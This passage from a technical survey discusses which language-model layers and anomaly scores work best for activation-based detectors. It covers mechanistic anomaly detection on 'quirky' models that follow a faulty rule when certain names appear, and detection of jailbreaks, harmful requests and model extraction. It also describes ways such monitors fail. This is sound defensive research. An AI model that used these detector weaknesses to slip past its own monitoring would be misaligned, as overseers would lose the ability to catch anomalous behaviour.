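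The intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10 and rose to a peak in every model. In Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, so it spanned roughly 20 to 60 per cent of the model's depth. In OPT, it lasted from layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second, usually lower peak near the end.

Two controls connect the main peak to language. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the text collections, the dimension stayed low at every layer. Shuffled text contains the same words, so vocabulary alone cannot explain the peak. In Pythia, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, the peak was absent at the start and grew as training went on.

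Cheng and colleagues then trained probes at each layer to find out what information was available:

- Probes for sentence length lost accuracy from about the start of the peak. Probes for the presence of particular words did badly there too, but tended to recover afterwards.
- Probes for swapped words, incoherent sentences and events in an implausible order came close to their best accuracy within the peak, and then mostly stayed there.
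- Classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments followed the same course as the probes for incoherent sentences.

These results show where abstract information first becomes available, but not that the final layer loses it. The later layers seem to keep the meaning and add back detail about wording, presumably because the model is about to output a word. This extra detail could hurt a detector trained without labels even if no information about meaning is lost.

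The same layer can show both this peak in intrinsic dimension and the drop in prompt entropy that Skean and colleagues found at mid-depth, because prompt entropy is measured across the tokens of one text, while intrinsic dimension here is measured across the last tokens of many texts.

Cheng and colleagues disagree with earlier work by Valeriani and colleagues, which associated semantic information with a low-dimensional valley after the peak. They suggest that differences in method may partly explain the disagreement, since the earlier study averaged over tokens and used a nearest-neighbour classifier. In their own results, an earlier peak correlated with better next-word prediction (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's onset and the model's average surprise), but the 15 data points came from only five models. Intrinsic dimension is a reasonable hint about where to look for abstract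 features, but it does not measure meaning.

### Single neurons

Researchers can also test at which layers individual features occur. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained sparse probes for more than 100 properties at every layer of seven Pythia models. A sparse probe is a linear probe limited to at most k neurons. With k = 1, it uses the single neuron that best predicts a property.

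Early layers mostly represented features through combinations of neurons, each of which responded to many unrelated phrases. For example, three neurons together could identify the phrase "social security", although none was specific to it. Most neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature of the wider context were in the middle layers. One responded to French text, and another to "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

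This is good evidence that middle layers represent context beyond the current word, but weak evidence that they represent semantic features, because a neuron for French stops activating when someone translates the text into English. The middle layers evidently contain information about form as well as meaning, so a detector that reads them could still flag a harmless text because of its language.

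Labels for neurons can also mislead. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly on their test set. In a fuller count, titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activity, and section headings accounted for the rest. Their probes used neurons inside the feed-forward networks, while most anomaly detectors use the residual stream.

### Sparse autoencoders

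Most features do not have a neuron to themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, which it picks from a large learned dictionary:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is zero or a positive number. Training reduces the sum of the approximation error and a penalty on the total size of the terms, λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …). The penalty drives most of the f values to zero. Researchers then inspect the texts that activate each direction and try to name the feature.

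In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Others responded both to code with security flaws and to general discussion of such flaws. These are much closer to semantic features than a neuron that responds to French is.

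But they don't show which layer is best. Templeton and colleagues trained only on the middle layer, which they chose in advance because they expected to find abstract features there. The same features might also exist in the last layer. Their dictionaries also left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained. *ScopeSAE* (2026) identifies training on a single layer as a general limitation. The earlier methods it reviews all train on one layer chosen in advance, so their features can only cover what that layer represents.

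*Less is Enough* (2026) compared three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, at 25, 50 and 75 per cent depth. The autoencoder reconstructed activations less well at 25 per cent than at the two later depths. For detecting toxic text, features from 50 per cent depth outperformed those from 75 per cent by 3.46 per cent. This result supports using the middle layer, but it covers only one task, and particular words are often a strong clue to toxicity. The comparison also left out the last quarter of the model's layers.

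Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) provide the best comparison of features across depth in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. A cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, takes the input to the feed-forward network at each layer and uses sparse features to reconstruct the outputs of that network and later ones. For each feature, they calculated what share of the text sequences that activated it were in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The feature's multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, calculated with the same formula as prompt entropy and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that responds only to French scores 0, one that responds equally often to all five languages scores 1, and one that responds equally often to only French and German scores about 0.43.

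Harrasse and colleagues trained four small 12-layer models on mixes of text ranging from 20 to 90 per cent English. In all four, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. A fifth model, trained without English, showed the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B showed it too, but models with only four layers did not.

The result answers a question left open by the work on Llama 2, because a model trained without English cannot use English as its internal language. It also confirms that language-independent features are more prominent halfway through the model than at its end. However, the custom 12-layer models have only about 178 million parameters, and a high multilingual score does not guarantee that a feature represents a concept, since a feature for digits could also score close to 1.

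### Comparisons with the brain

Some researchers compare models with brain recordings from people who hear or read the same text. Functional MRI (fMRI), for example, tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Researchers usually fit a linear map from a layer's activations to the recorded responses, then use it to predict new recordings. The correlation between the predicted and actual recordings is the layer's brain score.

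*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published between 2023 and 2025. Intermediate layers generally had higher brain scores than final ones, as an influential 2019 study had already reported. OPT models scored highest about three quarters of the way through, while the original LLaMA models peaked relatively early. In the speech model Whisper, scores rose steadily with depth, and in LLaVA, which processes images and text, the final layers had the strongest overall match.

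The review also describes Merlin and Toneva's attempt to rule out wording as the explanation. They controlled for information about individual words and for how well the model predicts the next word. Some match with the brain's language regions remained, so those two factors can't fully explain it.

A harder objection to answer is that a linear map may succeed because it has many varied inputs. López-Cardona and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and found that this correction shrank or even reversed the apparent advantage of larger models. Layers of one model all have activations of the same length, so the objection does not apply to them directly. But their intrinsic dimension differs, and another study in the review found higher brain scores at layers with higher intrinsic dimension. More varied activations might therefore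 improve the linear map regardless of what they represent.

Brain scores are therefore not fully independent of the evidence from geometry. López-Cardona and colleagues also judged qualitatively whether each study supported the hypothesis, because the studies used different data and measures. For these reasons, the agreement with the brain should have little influence on the choice of layer for a detector.

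### Readable information and used information

The main objection to most of these tests is that information may be readable from a layer without affecting what the model does. Barez and colleagues raise this objection about probes, and Gurnee and colleagues themselves warn that probing offers limited insight into causation.

The standard way to test whether a model uses an activation is to change it and see what happens to the output. When Gurnee and colleagues set their French neuron to zero in the smallest Pythia model, its prediction error rose by 8 per cent on French text and barely changed on other languages, so the model evidently used that neuron. Setting a single French neuron to zero in the largest model raised the error by only 0.2 per cent, which shows that a neuron can be an excellent indicator of a property and still contribute very little to the model's predictions.

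Wu and colleagues tested whether activations from English words could change the sentiment of text in other languages. They subtracted the activation for "Bad" from the activation for "Good" at an intermediate layer, and added the resulting vector while Llama 3 continued Spanish or Chinese texts. This changed the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as vectors from Spanish or Chinese words did, usually with little loss of fluency. An English vector should not work this well if the middle layers keep each language separate.

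They also intervened on 846 sums. Given "4=1+", Llama should write "3". When they shifted the activation from "three" towards "two", in up to 90 per cent of cases or more the model wrote "2" and then added "+1" to make the sum correct. The model could have made this repair simply by reading the "2" it had just written, so the repair doesn't establish that it reasoned deeply with the altered number. The interventions were at layer 25 in Llama 3 and layer 30 in Llama 2, which are at 78 and 94 per cent depth if these were the 32-layer versions. They therefore show that late layers use number concepts, but not that middle layers are special.

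A test on Python code used a layer closer to the middle, layer 17 of Llama 2. Adding the difference between the vectors for the English words "start" and "end" at that layer made the model write a `range` call with two arguments instead of one in up to 67 per cent of 159 cases.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) moved activations between a model trained only on English and one trained only on German. After a rotation to align the two sets of activations, inserting an English activation into the German model changed its factual prediction in 85 per cent of cases. The German model's later layers could therefore use information from a model that had never seen German. This makes it more plausible that shared features reflect the structure of language and the world, and not just the mixing of languages in training.

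Interventions also show that models use the information about language in their late layers. Harrasse and colleagues suppressed one output language and replaced it with another by changing a small set of features in the final layers. A model needs those features to write in the right language, so they are noise only to someone trying to measure meaning.

Interventions also have weaknesses. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on sums and code, success increased with the strength of the change, but a strong enough change may produce activations that no ordinary text would. The model's response then shows what effect a direction can have, which may differ from its normal effect. Templeton and colleagues, who also steered their model with individual features, acknowledge that they lack rigorous ways to check whether the features capture the model's actual computation. Most of these experiments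 changed one chosen layer, so they support the existence of usable concepts there but don't compare that layer with the final one.

Whether the model uses the information in its middle layers matters more for some anomalies than others. A detector can flag a request on an unfamiliar topic if the relevant information is readable from the activations, even if the model doesn't use it. Mechanistic anomaly detection also needs to know what the model uses, because it looks for answers reached in an unusual way. If a middle-layer activation is unusual in a direction that the later layers don't use, the anomaly score will rise even though the model reached its answer in the normal way.

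## Scoring how unusual an activation is

Even with a good layer, a badly chosen anomaly score can lead to poor detection. Besides the layer, the developer has to choose how to represent each text as one vector, how to score that vector against the reference data and where to set the threshold.

New texts need exactly the same treatment as the reference texts. If the reference texts end with a chat marker and the new ones don't, a last-token detector will mostly measure the missing marker.

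### One vector per text

A text is usually represented by its last token's activation or by the mean activation over all its tokens. Xiao and Fan (2025), in *Text-ADBench*, compared the two on twelve anomaly detection tasks, made from labelled texts by treating some labels as normal and others as anomalous. Their models included versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral that had been further trained to produce embeddings. The last token, a marker for the end of the text, usually worked better than the mean, but the mean was sometimes much better. With one version of Llama 3, the end marker gave an average AUROC of 0.91 for detecting spam text messages, compared with 0.72 for the mean. With another version, on a task built from Wikipedia categories, the mean scored 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the end marker.

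Averaging can also erase an anomaly completely. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts in which each token's activation consists of two numbers. In normal texts, one token's activation is near (1, 1) and the other's is near (−1, −1). In anomalous texts, the activations are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no score that uses only the average can separate them.

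AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a set of directions w and gives each token z a weight proportional to exp(β w·z), so tokens that point along w count for more. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the weighted average of w·z is about 1.9 for the normal texts and 0 for the anomalous ones. If β is zero, all weights are equal, and with as many directions as the activation has numbers, the score reduces to the Mahalanobis distance of the plain average.

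Hofmann and colleagues tested this on PEGASUS, a summarisation model, with BBC news as the reference data. The anomalies were articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. With a threshold that let 95 per cent of normal texts pass, the Mahalanobis distance of the average missed 39.7 per cent of anomalies, and AP-OOD missed 4.7 per cent. The difference was largest for CNN and Daily Mail articles, where the miss rate fell from 92.2 to 12.9 per cent.

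On a translation model, the miss rate fell only from 80.5 to 75.3 per cent, so averaging was not the main problem there. AP-OOD also learns which directions to measure, which may explain some of its advantage. A developer with a few known anomalies to test on can try a simpler method, scoring the last token and the average separately and comparing the results.

### The Mahalanobis distance

For a single number x, a simple anomaly score is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean, (x − μ)²/σ². For several uncorrelated numbers, these scores can be added. But the numbers in an activation are correlated, so adding their scores counts some departures several times and misses unusual combinations of values.

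The solution is to measure along directions in which the reference data are uncorrelated. These are the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of the covariance matrix Σ, and the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along them. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (u₁·(x − μ))²/λ₁ + (u₂·(x − μ))²/λ₂ + …

or, in matrix form,

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average of the N reference vectors and Σ is the average of (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ over them.

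Suppose each activation has two numbers, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The reference data then form a narrow cloud along the diagonal, with a variance of 1.8 in the direction (1, 1) and 0.2 in the direction (1, −1). The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both at a squared Euclidean distance of 4.5 from the centre. The first lies along the cloud, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.5/1.8 = 2.5. The second lies across the cloud, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.5/0.2 = 22.5, which reflects how unusual the combination is even though neither number is unusual by itself.

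The same score follows from assuming that the reference data have a Gaussian distribution. As *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) points out in a study of linguistic anomalies, low likelihood under a fitted Gaussian corresponds exactly to high Mahalanobis distance. For activations with D numbers, the density is

p(x) = exp(−d²/2) / ((2π)^(D/2) |Σ|^(1/2))

and taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p(x) = d²/2 + a constant

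Ranking cases by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by improbability, so the two scores have the same AUROC. In the example, the density at (1.5, 1.5) is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times the density at (1.5, −1.5).

The formula works for any data with an invertible covariance matrix, but the ranking can be misleading if the reference data form separate clusters. If an airline's assistant handles flight bookings and lost luggage, the mean may fall in an empty region between those two clusters. An odd request whose activation lands there would get a very low anomaly score. When the reference data have labels, a developer can compute a mean for each group and use the distance to the nearest mean.

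### When dimensions outnumber examples

A covariance matrix for activations with 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries. An estimate from N examples has nonzero variance in at most N − 1 directions. With 500 examples, the estimated variance is therefore zero in at least 3,597 directions, and the formula divides by zero. A common workaround, the pseudoinverse, leaves those directions out, so an anomaly that lies only in them adds nothing to the score.

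Having more examples than dimensions does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the developer fits Σ to 8,192 examples from a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions. These examples have an average squared distance of exactly 4,096 from their own mean. New examples from the same Gaussian average about 8,200, because the fit underestimates the variance in its narrowest directions and the distance calculation divides by that variance. A threshold based on the fitted examples' distances would flag nearly every new example.

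Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much detection suffers when the covariance matrix is estimated from too few examples. They used RoBERTa, a bidirectional model whose activations have 768 numbers. They trained it to recognise what users want from an assistant, with five examples per type of request, and used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest type's mean to detect requests of unknown types. With a covariance matrix estimated from 60 examples, the AUROC was 0.85. When they kept the same model but estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples, it rose to 0.99, which shows that the activations already contained the necessary information. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, well below the 768 numbers in each activation.

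Shrinkage is a remedy that needs no further data. It mixes the estimated matrix with a much simpler one, in which every direction has the average variance:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + α × (average variance) × I

where I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. Each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − α)λ + α × (average eigenvalue), so none remains at zero. In the two-number example, α = 0.1 changes the variances from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.72 and 0.28, and the squared distances from 2.5 and 22.5 to about 2.6 and 16.1. The contrast is smaller, but it depends less on an accurate estimate of the narrow direction. At α = 1 the score is just the ordinary distance on a different scale.

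Talur and colleagues used α = 0.1 throughout. They also tried keeping only the diagonal of Σ, which treats all the numbers in an activation as uncorrelated. The AUROCs with five examples per type were:

| Dataset | Examples | Plain covariance | Shrinkage | Diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad types | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 | 0.905 |
| ROSTD, all types | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 | 0.939 |
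| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.944 |

Shrinkage helps most when examples are scarcest, and with 1,500 examples from CLINC150 it no longer helped. The last column shows that the correlations contributed very little. The gain came from avoiding a bad inverse, so a developer with a few dozen examples may do equally well with the diagonal alone. Choosing α by the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which minimises the expected error of the estimated matrix, gave almost the same results as fixing it at 0.1. These results are for the last layer of a model trained on the task, so the number of examples needed at a middle layer of a larger model could be quite different.

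The other common remedy is projection. The developer keeps only the directions in which the reference data vary most, usually found by principal component analysis (PCA), and computes the distance within them. This makes the matrix small enough to estimate, but it can remove the anomaly. If one keeps only the direction (1, 1) in the two-number example, the point (1.5, −1.5) projects to zero and looks normal. *TrajGuard* (2026), a method for detecting attacks while a model writes its answer, uses both remedies, first projecting activations with PCA and then shrinking the covariance. It also fits a second Gaussian to malicious examples, so it is not a pure anomaly detector.

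### The simplified relative score

Some activations are far from the mean in every respect, perhaps because a text is long or oddly formatted. A relative score tries to remove this general component by subtracting a second distance. The original relative Mahalanobis distance takes the second distance from a Gaussian fitted to a broader set of data. In 2022, researchers who wanted to pick out harmful requests by their distance from helpful ones introduced a simplified version that needs no broader set. It subtracts the distance computed from the same reference data with all correlations ignored:

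score = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ)

Both variances in the two-number example are 1, so the second term is the ordinary squared distance:

| Point | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Diagonal-only distance | Simplified relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 4.5 | −2 |
| (3, 3) | 10 | 18 | −8 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 22.5 | 4.5 | 18 |

The score clearly separates (1.5, −1.5) from the rest. However, it gives (3, 3) a lower anomaly score than the centre of the data, although that point is rare, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 10. Points further out along the cloud would score lower still. The simplified score is therefore suitable only if anomalies break the usual correlations. If they are extreme versions of normal cases, the most extreme ones get the lowest scores.

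Results from two later studies of "quirky" models, which answer by a faulty rule when certain names appear in the prompt, favored the plain distance. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) found that subtracting the diagonal lowered the average AUROC for all seven types of probe tested, for instance from 0.94 to 0.90. Johnston and colleagues dropped the simplified score after it performed poorly in preliminary experiments.

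This is weak evidence against the score in general. The studies share an author and a type of anomaly, and the second gives no figures. The first computed distances between probe outputs rather than activations. It also describes the method as subtracting the diagonal from the covariance matrix, a different calculation that, taken literally, would score (1.5, 1.5) at about 5.6 and (1.5, −1.5) at about −5.6, the reverse of the intended order. The plain distance is still the safer default because its behaviour is easier to predict.

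### Setting the threshold

If activations were Gaussian, developers could calculate the threshold from theory. In two dimensions, 95 per cent of normal cases would have a squared Mahalanobis distance below 5.99, so (1.5, 1.5) would count as normal and (1.5, −1.5) as unusual. But real activations may be far from Gaussian, and estimation error inflates the distances of new cases. Developers therefore score normal texts that they left out of the fit and set the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of those scores.

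The number of normal texts used to set the threshold limits how low a false positive rate one can aim for. With 1,000 texts, a nominal rate of 5 per cent is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points, but a nominal rate of 0.1 per cent would depend on the single highest score. A busy service may need a rate that low, and setting the threshold reliably would then require tens of thousands of texts.

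The phrase "false positive rate at 95 per cent true positive rate" has two meanings in published results, because some papers treat anomalies as the positive class and others treat normal cases as positive. Talur and colleagues report both rates for the same detector with 60 examples. A threshold that catches 95 per cent of anomalies also flags 38 per cent of normal requests, while one that passes 95 per cent of normal requests misses 75 per cent of anomalies.

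### Other anomaly scores

The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new activation to its k-th closest reference example. It doesn't depend on the cloud having a particular shape, so it works well with the airline's two clusters, but the developer has to store every reference vector. The developer can also use cosine similarity instead of distance. This ignores the length of activations, which helps if length is mostly noise but makes anomalies with unusual lengths harder to detect.

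A distance of two units may be large near a tight cluster of routine bookings but small among varied complaints. The local outlier factor accounts for this by comparing the density of the reference data around a case with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a value of 2 means that the data around the case are roughly half as dense as the data around its neighbours.

Data depth measures how central a point is. Halfspace depth is the smallest share of the reference data that lies on one side of any flat boundary through the point. In the two-number example with Gaussian data, it is about 6 per cent for (1.5, 1.5) and one in a million for (1.5, −1.5). This definition is not useful in high dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, practically every new point has a depth of zero, because some boundary through it has no reference data on one side. Practical versions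 average over many directions instead of taking the smallest share.

A normalizing flow is a neural network that reshapes the cloud into a simple distribution through reversible steps. If f is the network and q the density of the simple distribution, the anomaly score is

−log p(x) = −log q(f(x)) − log |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant accounts for how much the network stretches or compresses space around x. In principle this captures any shape of cloud, although training the network takes much more data than estimating a mean.

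With sparse autoencoder features, a developer can instead count the features that are active in the new case but were never active in the reference data. The developer can then look up what those features respond to, which is information a distance doesn't provide. The count depends on the number of reference examples, since many harmless features will never be active in a small set.

Johnston and colleagues tried most of these scores on quirky versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The average AUROC was 0.76 for the local outlier factor, 0.74 for both the Mahalanobis distance and the count of new features, and 0.58 for the density from a normalizing flow. The flow and the autoencoder came from the original model, before the training that made it quirky, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Across tasks and layers, the results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local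 outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for the feature count. These three scores evidently work well or badly on the same tasks and layers, so replacing one with another is unlikely to fix a detector that fails.

Xiao and Fan compared ten scores, though not the Mahalanobis distance. An autoencoder in their comparison is a network that compresses an embedding and reconstructs it, with the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal data into a small sphere and scores cases by their distance from its centre. The table gives the average AUROC over the twelve tasks, first across all 33 embeddings and then with the best embedding for each task:

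| Score | Average over embeddings | Best embedding per task |
|---|---|---|
| k nearest neighbours | 0.777 | 0.907 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.783 | 0.882 |
| Autoencoder | 0.789 | 0.895 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.701 | 0.850 |

With the best embeddings, the deep methods did no better than the simple ones. But picking the best embedding requires labelled anomalies, and when results were averaged across embeddings, the autoencoder did slightly better. The choice of embedding mattered more than the choice among the top three scores. This seems to be the benchmark's main practical lesson, and it supports working on the layer and the pooling rule before trying a complicated score.

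However, simple scores sometimes miss more anomalies than Deep SVDD does. In Hofmann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, Deep SVDD missed 27.8 per cent of anomalies, the Mahalanobis distance 39.7 per cent and nearest neighbours 60.6 per cent. In translation, all three missed between 80 and 83 per cent.

Some anomalies were hard to detect with almost every combination of embedding and score. When Xiao and Fan used positive film reviews as reference data and negative ones as anomalies, the AUROC averaged over scores was between 0.44 and 0.56 for every embedding, which is close to guessing. Reviews also differ in film, length and style, and these differences can easily outweigh the difference in sentiment.

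### Scoring a batch of cases at once

Attackers can write requests that look normal individually but shift the overall traffic. Suppose an attack raises a request's anomaly score by one standard deviation on average, too little to stand out. If 5 per cent of a batch of 1,500 requests are attacks, the batch's average score rises by 0.05 standard deviations. Random variation in that average is 1/√1,500, or about 0.026 standard deviations, so the shift is nearly twice the noise. In a batch of 6,000 with the same share of attacks, it would be nearly four times.

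A two-sample test goes further and compares whole distributions, so it can detect changes that leave the average score the same. A widely used one is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It requires a similarity function k(x, y), such as exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart at a rate set by the width h. For a new batch and a reference batch,

MMD² = average k within the new batch + average k within the reference batch − 2 × average k between the batches

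The averages within a batch leave out each vector's similarity to itself. If both batches come from the same source, vectors from different batches are as similar as vectors from the same batch, so the result is close to zero.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic*, used MMD to detect customers who send a model many queries in order to train a copy of it. They set the threshold by comparing normal batches with each other and taking the 95th percentile, so they needed no examples of attacks. With 1,500 queries per batch, the results were:

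| Share of attack queries | Batches flagged by MMD | Batches flagged by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |

The Mahalanobis distance appears to do better than MMD at 5 per cent, but it also raises far more false alarms. MMD's false alarm rate is well below the nominal 5 per cent, probably because Liu and colleagues average each new batch's score over 20 reference batches but set the threshold from single comparisons, which are noisier. A looser threshold would presumably let MMD catch more of the diluted attacks.

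These vectors came from a separate embedding model. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) applies the idea to a language model's own activations, again with only attack-free reference data. Its test adapts to the data instead of using a fixed similarity function. On a collection of Llama 3 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around the model's safety training), it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

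A batch-level flag doesn't identify the requests responsible, and a harmless change in traffic, such as a holiday rush, can also trigger it. The adaptive test partly addresses the first problem by returning the features of the activations that distinguish the batch from the reference data. On the Llama 3 prompts, these features divided jailbreaks into direct requests and requests wrapped in elaborate scaffolding, two groups that lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Harmless prompts showed the same division, so the test may partly be detecting a style of prompting that attackers share with ordinary users.

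## Comparing, choosing and combining layers

Researchers test the second claim, that detectors find anomalies better in middle layers than in the final one, by running the same detector at every layer and comparing the results. The final layer is often not the best. But the best layer varies between anomalies and is often in the upper part of the model, and a developer without examples of anomalies cannot tell which layer it is. Combining layers avoids having to choose one and usually improves detection, although simply averaging their scores can be much worse than using the final layer alone.

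### Helpful and harmful requests

The claim about middle layers dates to at least 2022, when *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described a detector fitted only to requests for help. The anomalies came from crowdworkers whose job was to provoke language models into harmful answers, such as help planning a bank robbery. The detector used one activation vector per prompt and the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance. The researchers tried it at different layers of models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

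Detection improved with model size, and in the large models the middle layers did best. The highest AUROC, about 0.85, came from the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model. The simplified relative score beat the plain Mahalanobis distance at every layer of every model, which it did not do in the later studies of quirky models. This may be because harmful requests break the usual correlations between the numbers in an activation more than quirky answers do.

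The researchers then trained a linear classifier to separate all the helpful requests from ten harmful examples, which they duplicated until the two groups were the same size. This raised the AUROC to 0.94 in the largest model. A model with only four layers and 13 million parameters reached 0.86, about the same as a model 4,000 times its size reached without any harmful examples. In this experiment, they used a middle layer in the larger models but the last layer in the two smallest.

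The helpful and harmful requests came from two separate collection tasks with different instructions. People trying to provoke a model probably also write differently from people who want help with an email. Part of the 0.85 may therefore reflect style, and the middle layers may have done best because they represent style well.

### The best layer depends on the anomaly

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* compared layers on a much wider range of anomalies. It used about 180 pairs of datasets in English, French, German and Spanish, with one dataset as the normal data and the other as the anomalies. The models were six versions of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each fine-tuned as a classifier on the labels of the normal dataset. For example, a model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative had to recognise questions to a bank as anomalies.

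For the film-review model, the AUROC at a given layer varied greatly with the anomalous dataset and the anomaly score, and the last layer was rarely the best. Averaged over all pairs and models, the results were:

| Anomaly score | Last layer | Best layer for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Cosine similarity to the nearest reference text | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Data depth | 0.66 | 0.90 |

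The large improvement is for data depth, which did badly on the last layer. The two scores that a developer is more likely to use already did fairly well there, and even a perfect choice of layer would have added only 0.03 to 0.05.

These models also can't be used to test the usual explanation for a weak final layer, which is that it mostly serves to predict the next word, because a classifier's final layer predicts a label. That layer may lose information that doesn't help separate positive reviews from negative ones, including signs that a text isn't a review at all.

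### Why the best layer's score is too optimistic

The right-hand column of the table shows what an oracle would achieve by knowing the anomalies in advance and picking the layer that detects them best. A real detector will do worse, for two reasons.

Noise is one reason the highest score among the layers can overstate that layer's true performance. Suppose all 12 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.90, and each measurement has a random error of about 0.02 because the test set is limited. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 12 measurements will be about 0.93 on average, although no layer is better than any other. In practice the inflation is smaller, because all layers are tested on the same texts and their errors are correlated. A larger test set reduces it further.

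A larger test set doesn't solve the other problem, which is that the oracle can use a different layer for each kind of anomaly, while a developer has to choose a layer before the anomaly arrives. Suppose layer 6 has an AUROC of 0.95 for bank questions and 0.80 for tweets, and layer 10 has the reverse. The oracle averages 0.95, but either layer alone averages 0.875. So in the comparison above, using a single layer for every pair with the Mahalanobis distance could improve on the last layer by at most 0.03, and probably by less.

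Choosing the layer on half of the anomalies and testing it on the other half removes only the first problem. Both halves contain the same kind of anomaly, so the test doesn't show how well the layer would work on a new kind. A fairer test would be to choose the layer on some kinds of anomaly and report the results on others. The AUROC of 0.85 for harmful requests had neither safeguard, since it was the highest across all layers and models.

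### Combining the scores of all layers

The main proposal in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* is to use every layer and let a second anomaly detector combine the results. For a classifier with 12 layers and five classes, it works as follows:

1. Compute an ordinary anomaly score for the text at each layer, once for each class. This gives five lists of 12 scores.
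2. Treat each list as a new vector. A second detector, fitted to the same kind of list for normal texts of that class, scores how unusual the list is.
3. Keep the lowest of the five results, since a normal text should look normal for at least one class.
4. Flag the text if that result is above a threshold.

The cosine score doesn't use classes, so there the method produces a single list and skips the third step. No step requires anomalous examples.

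A second detector can do better than an average when one layer's scores are much noisier than another's. Suppose normal texts score about 10 at one layer, with a standard deviation of 1, and about 100 at another, with a standard deviation of 20. A new text scores 15 and 100. The first score is five standard deviations too high, which is a clear anomaly. But the average of the two scores is 57.5, only slightly above the normal average of 55, which has a standard deviation of about 10. A detector fitted to the normal range of scores at each layer would flag the text.

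One of the second detectors tested is an isolation forest. It splits the reference vectors again and again at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate a vector from all the others. Unusual vectors end up alone after only a few splits. Another is the version of data depth that averages over many directions. The average AUROCs were:

| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Plain average of layers | Isolation forest | Data depth |
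|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Data depth | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The best combination, cosine similarity followed by data depth, beat the oracle's 0.97 and reduced the false positive rate at a 95 per cent true positive rate from 22 to 2 per cent. It can outperform the oracle because the second detector can detect patterns across layers that no single layer shows.

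However, this was the best of fifteen combinations on the same benchmark, and data depth worked poorly as the second detector for the Mahalanobis distance. The isolation forest is a safer choice because it improved on the last layer with all three scores, although the gain was only 0.02 for the Mahalanobis distance and for cosine similarity, which is small compared with the differences between datasets. The plain average of Mahalanobis distances is clearly a poor choice.

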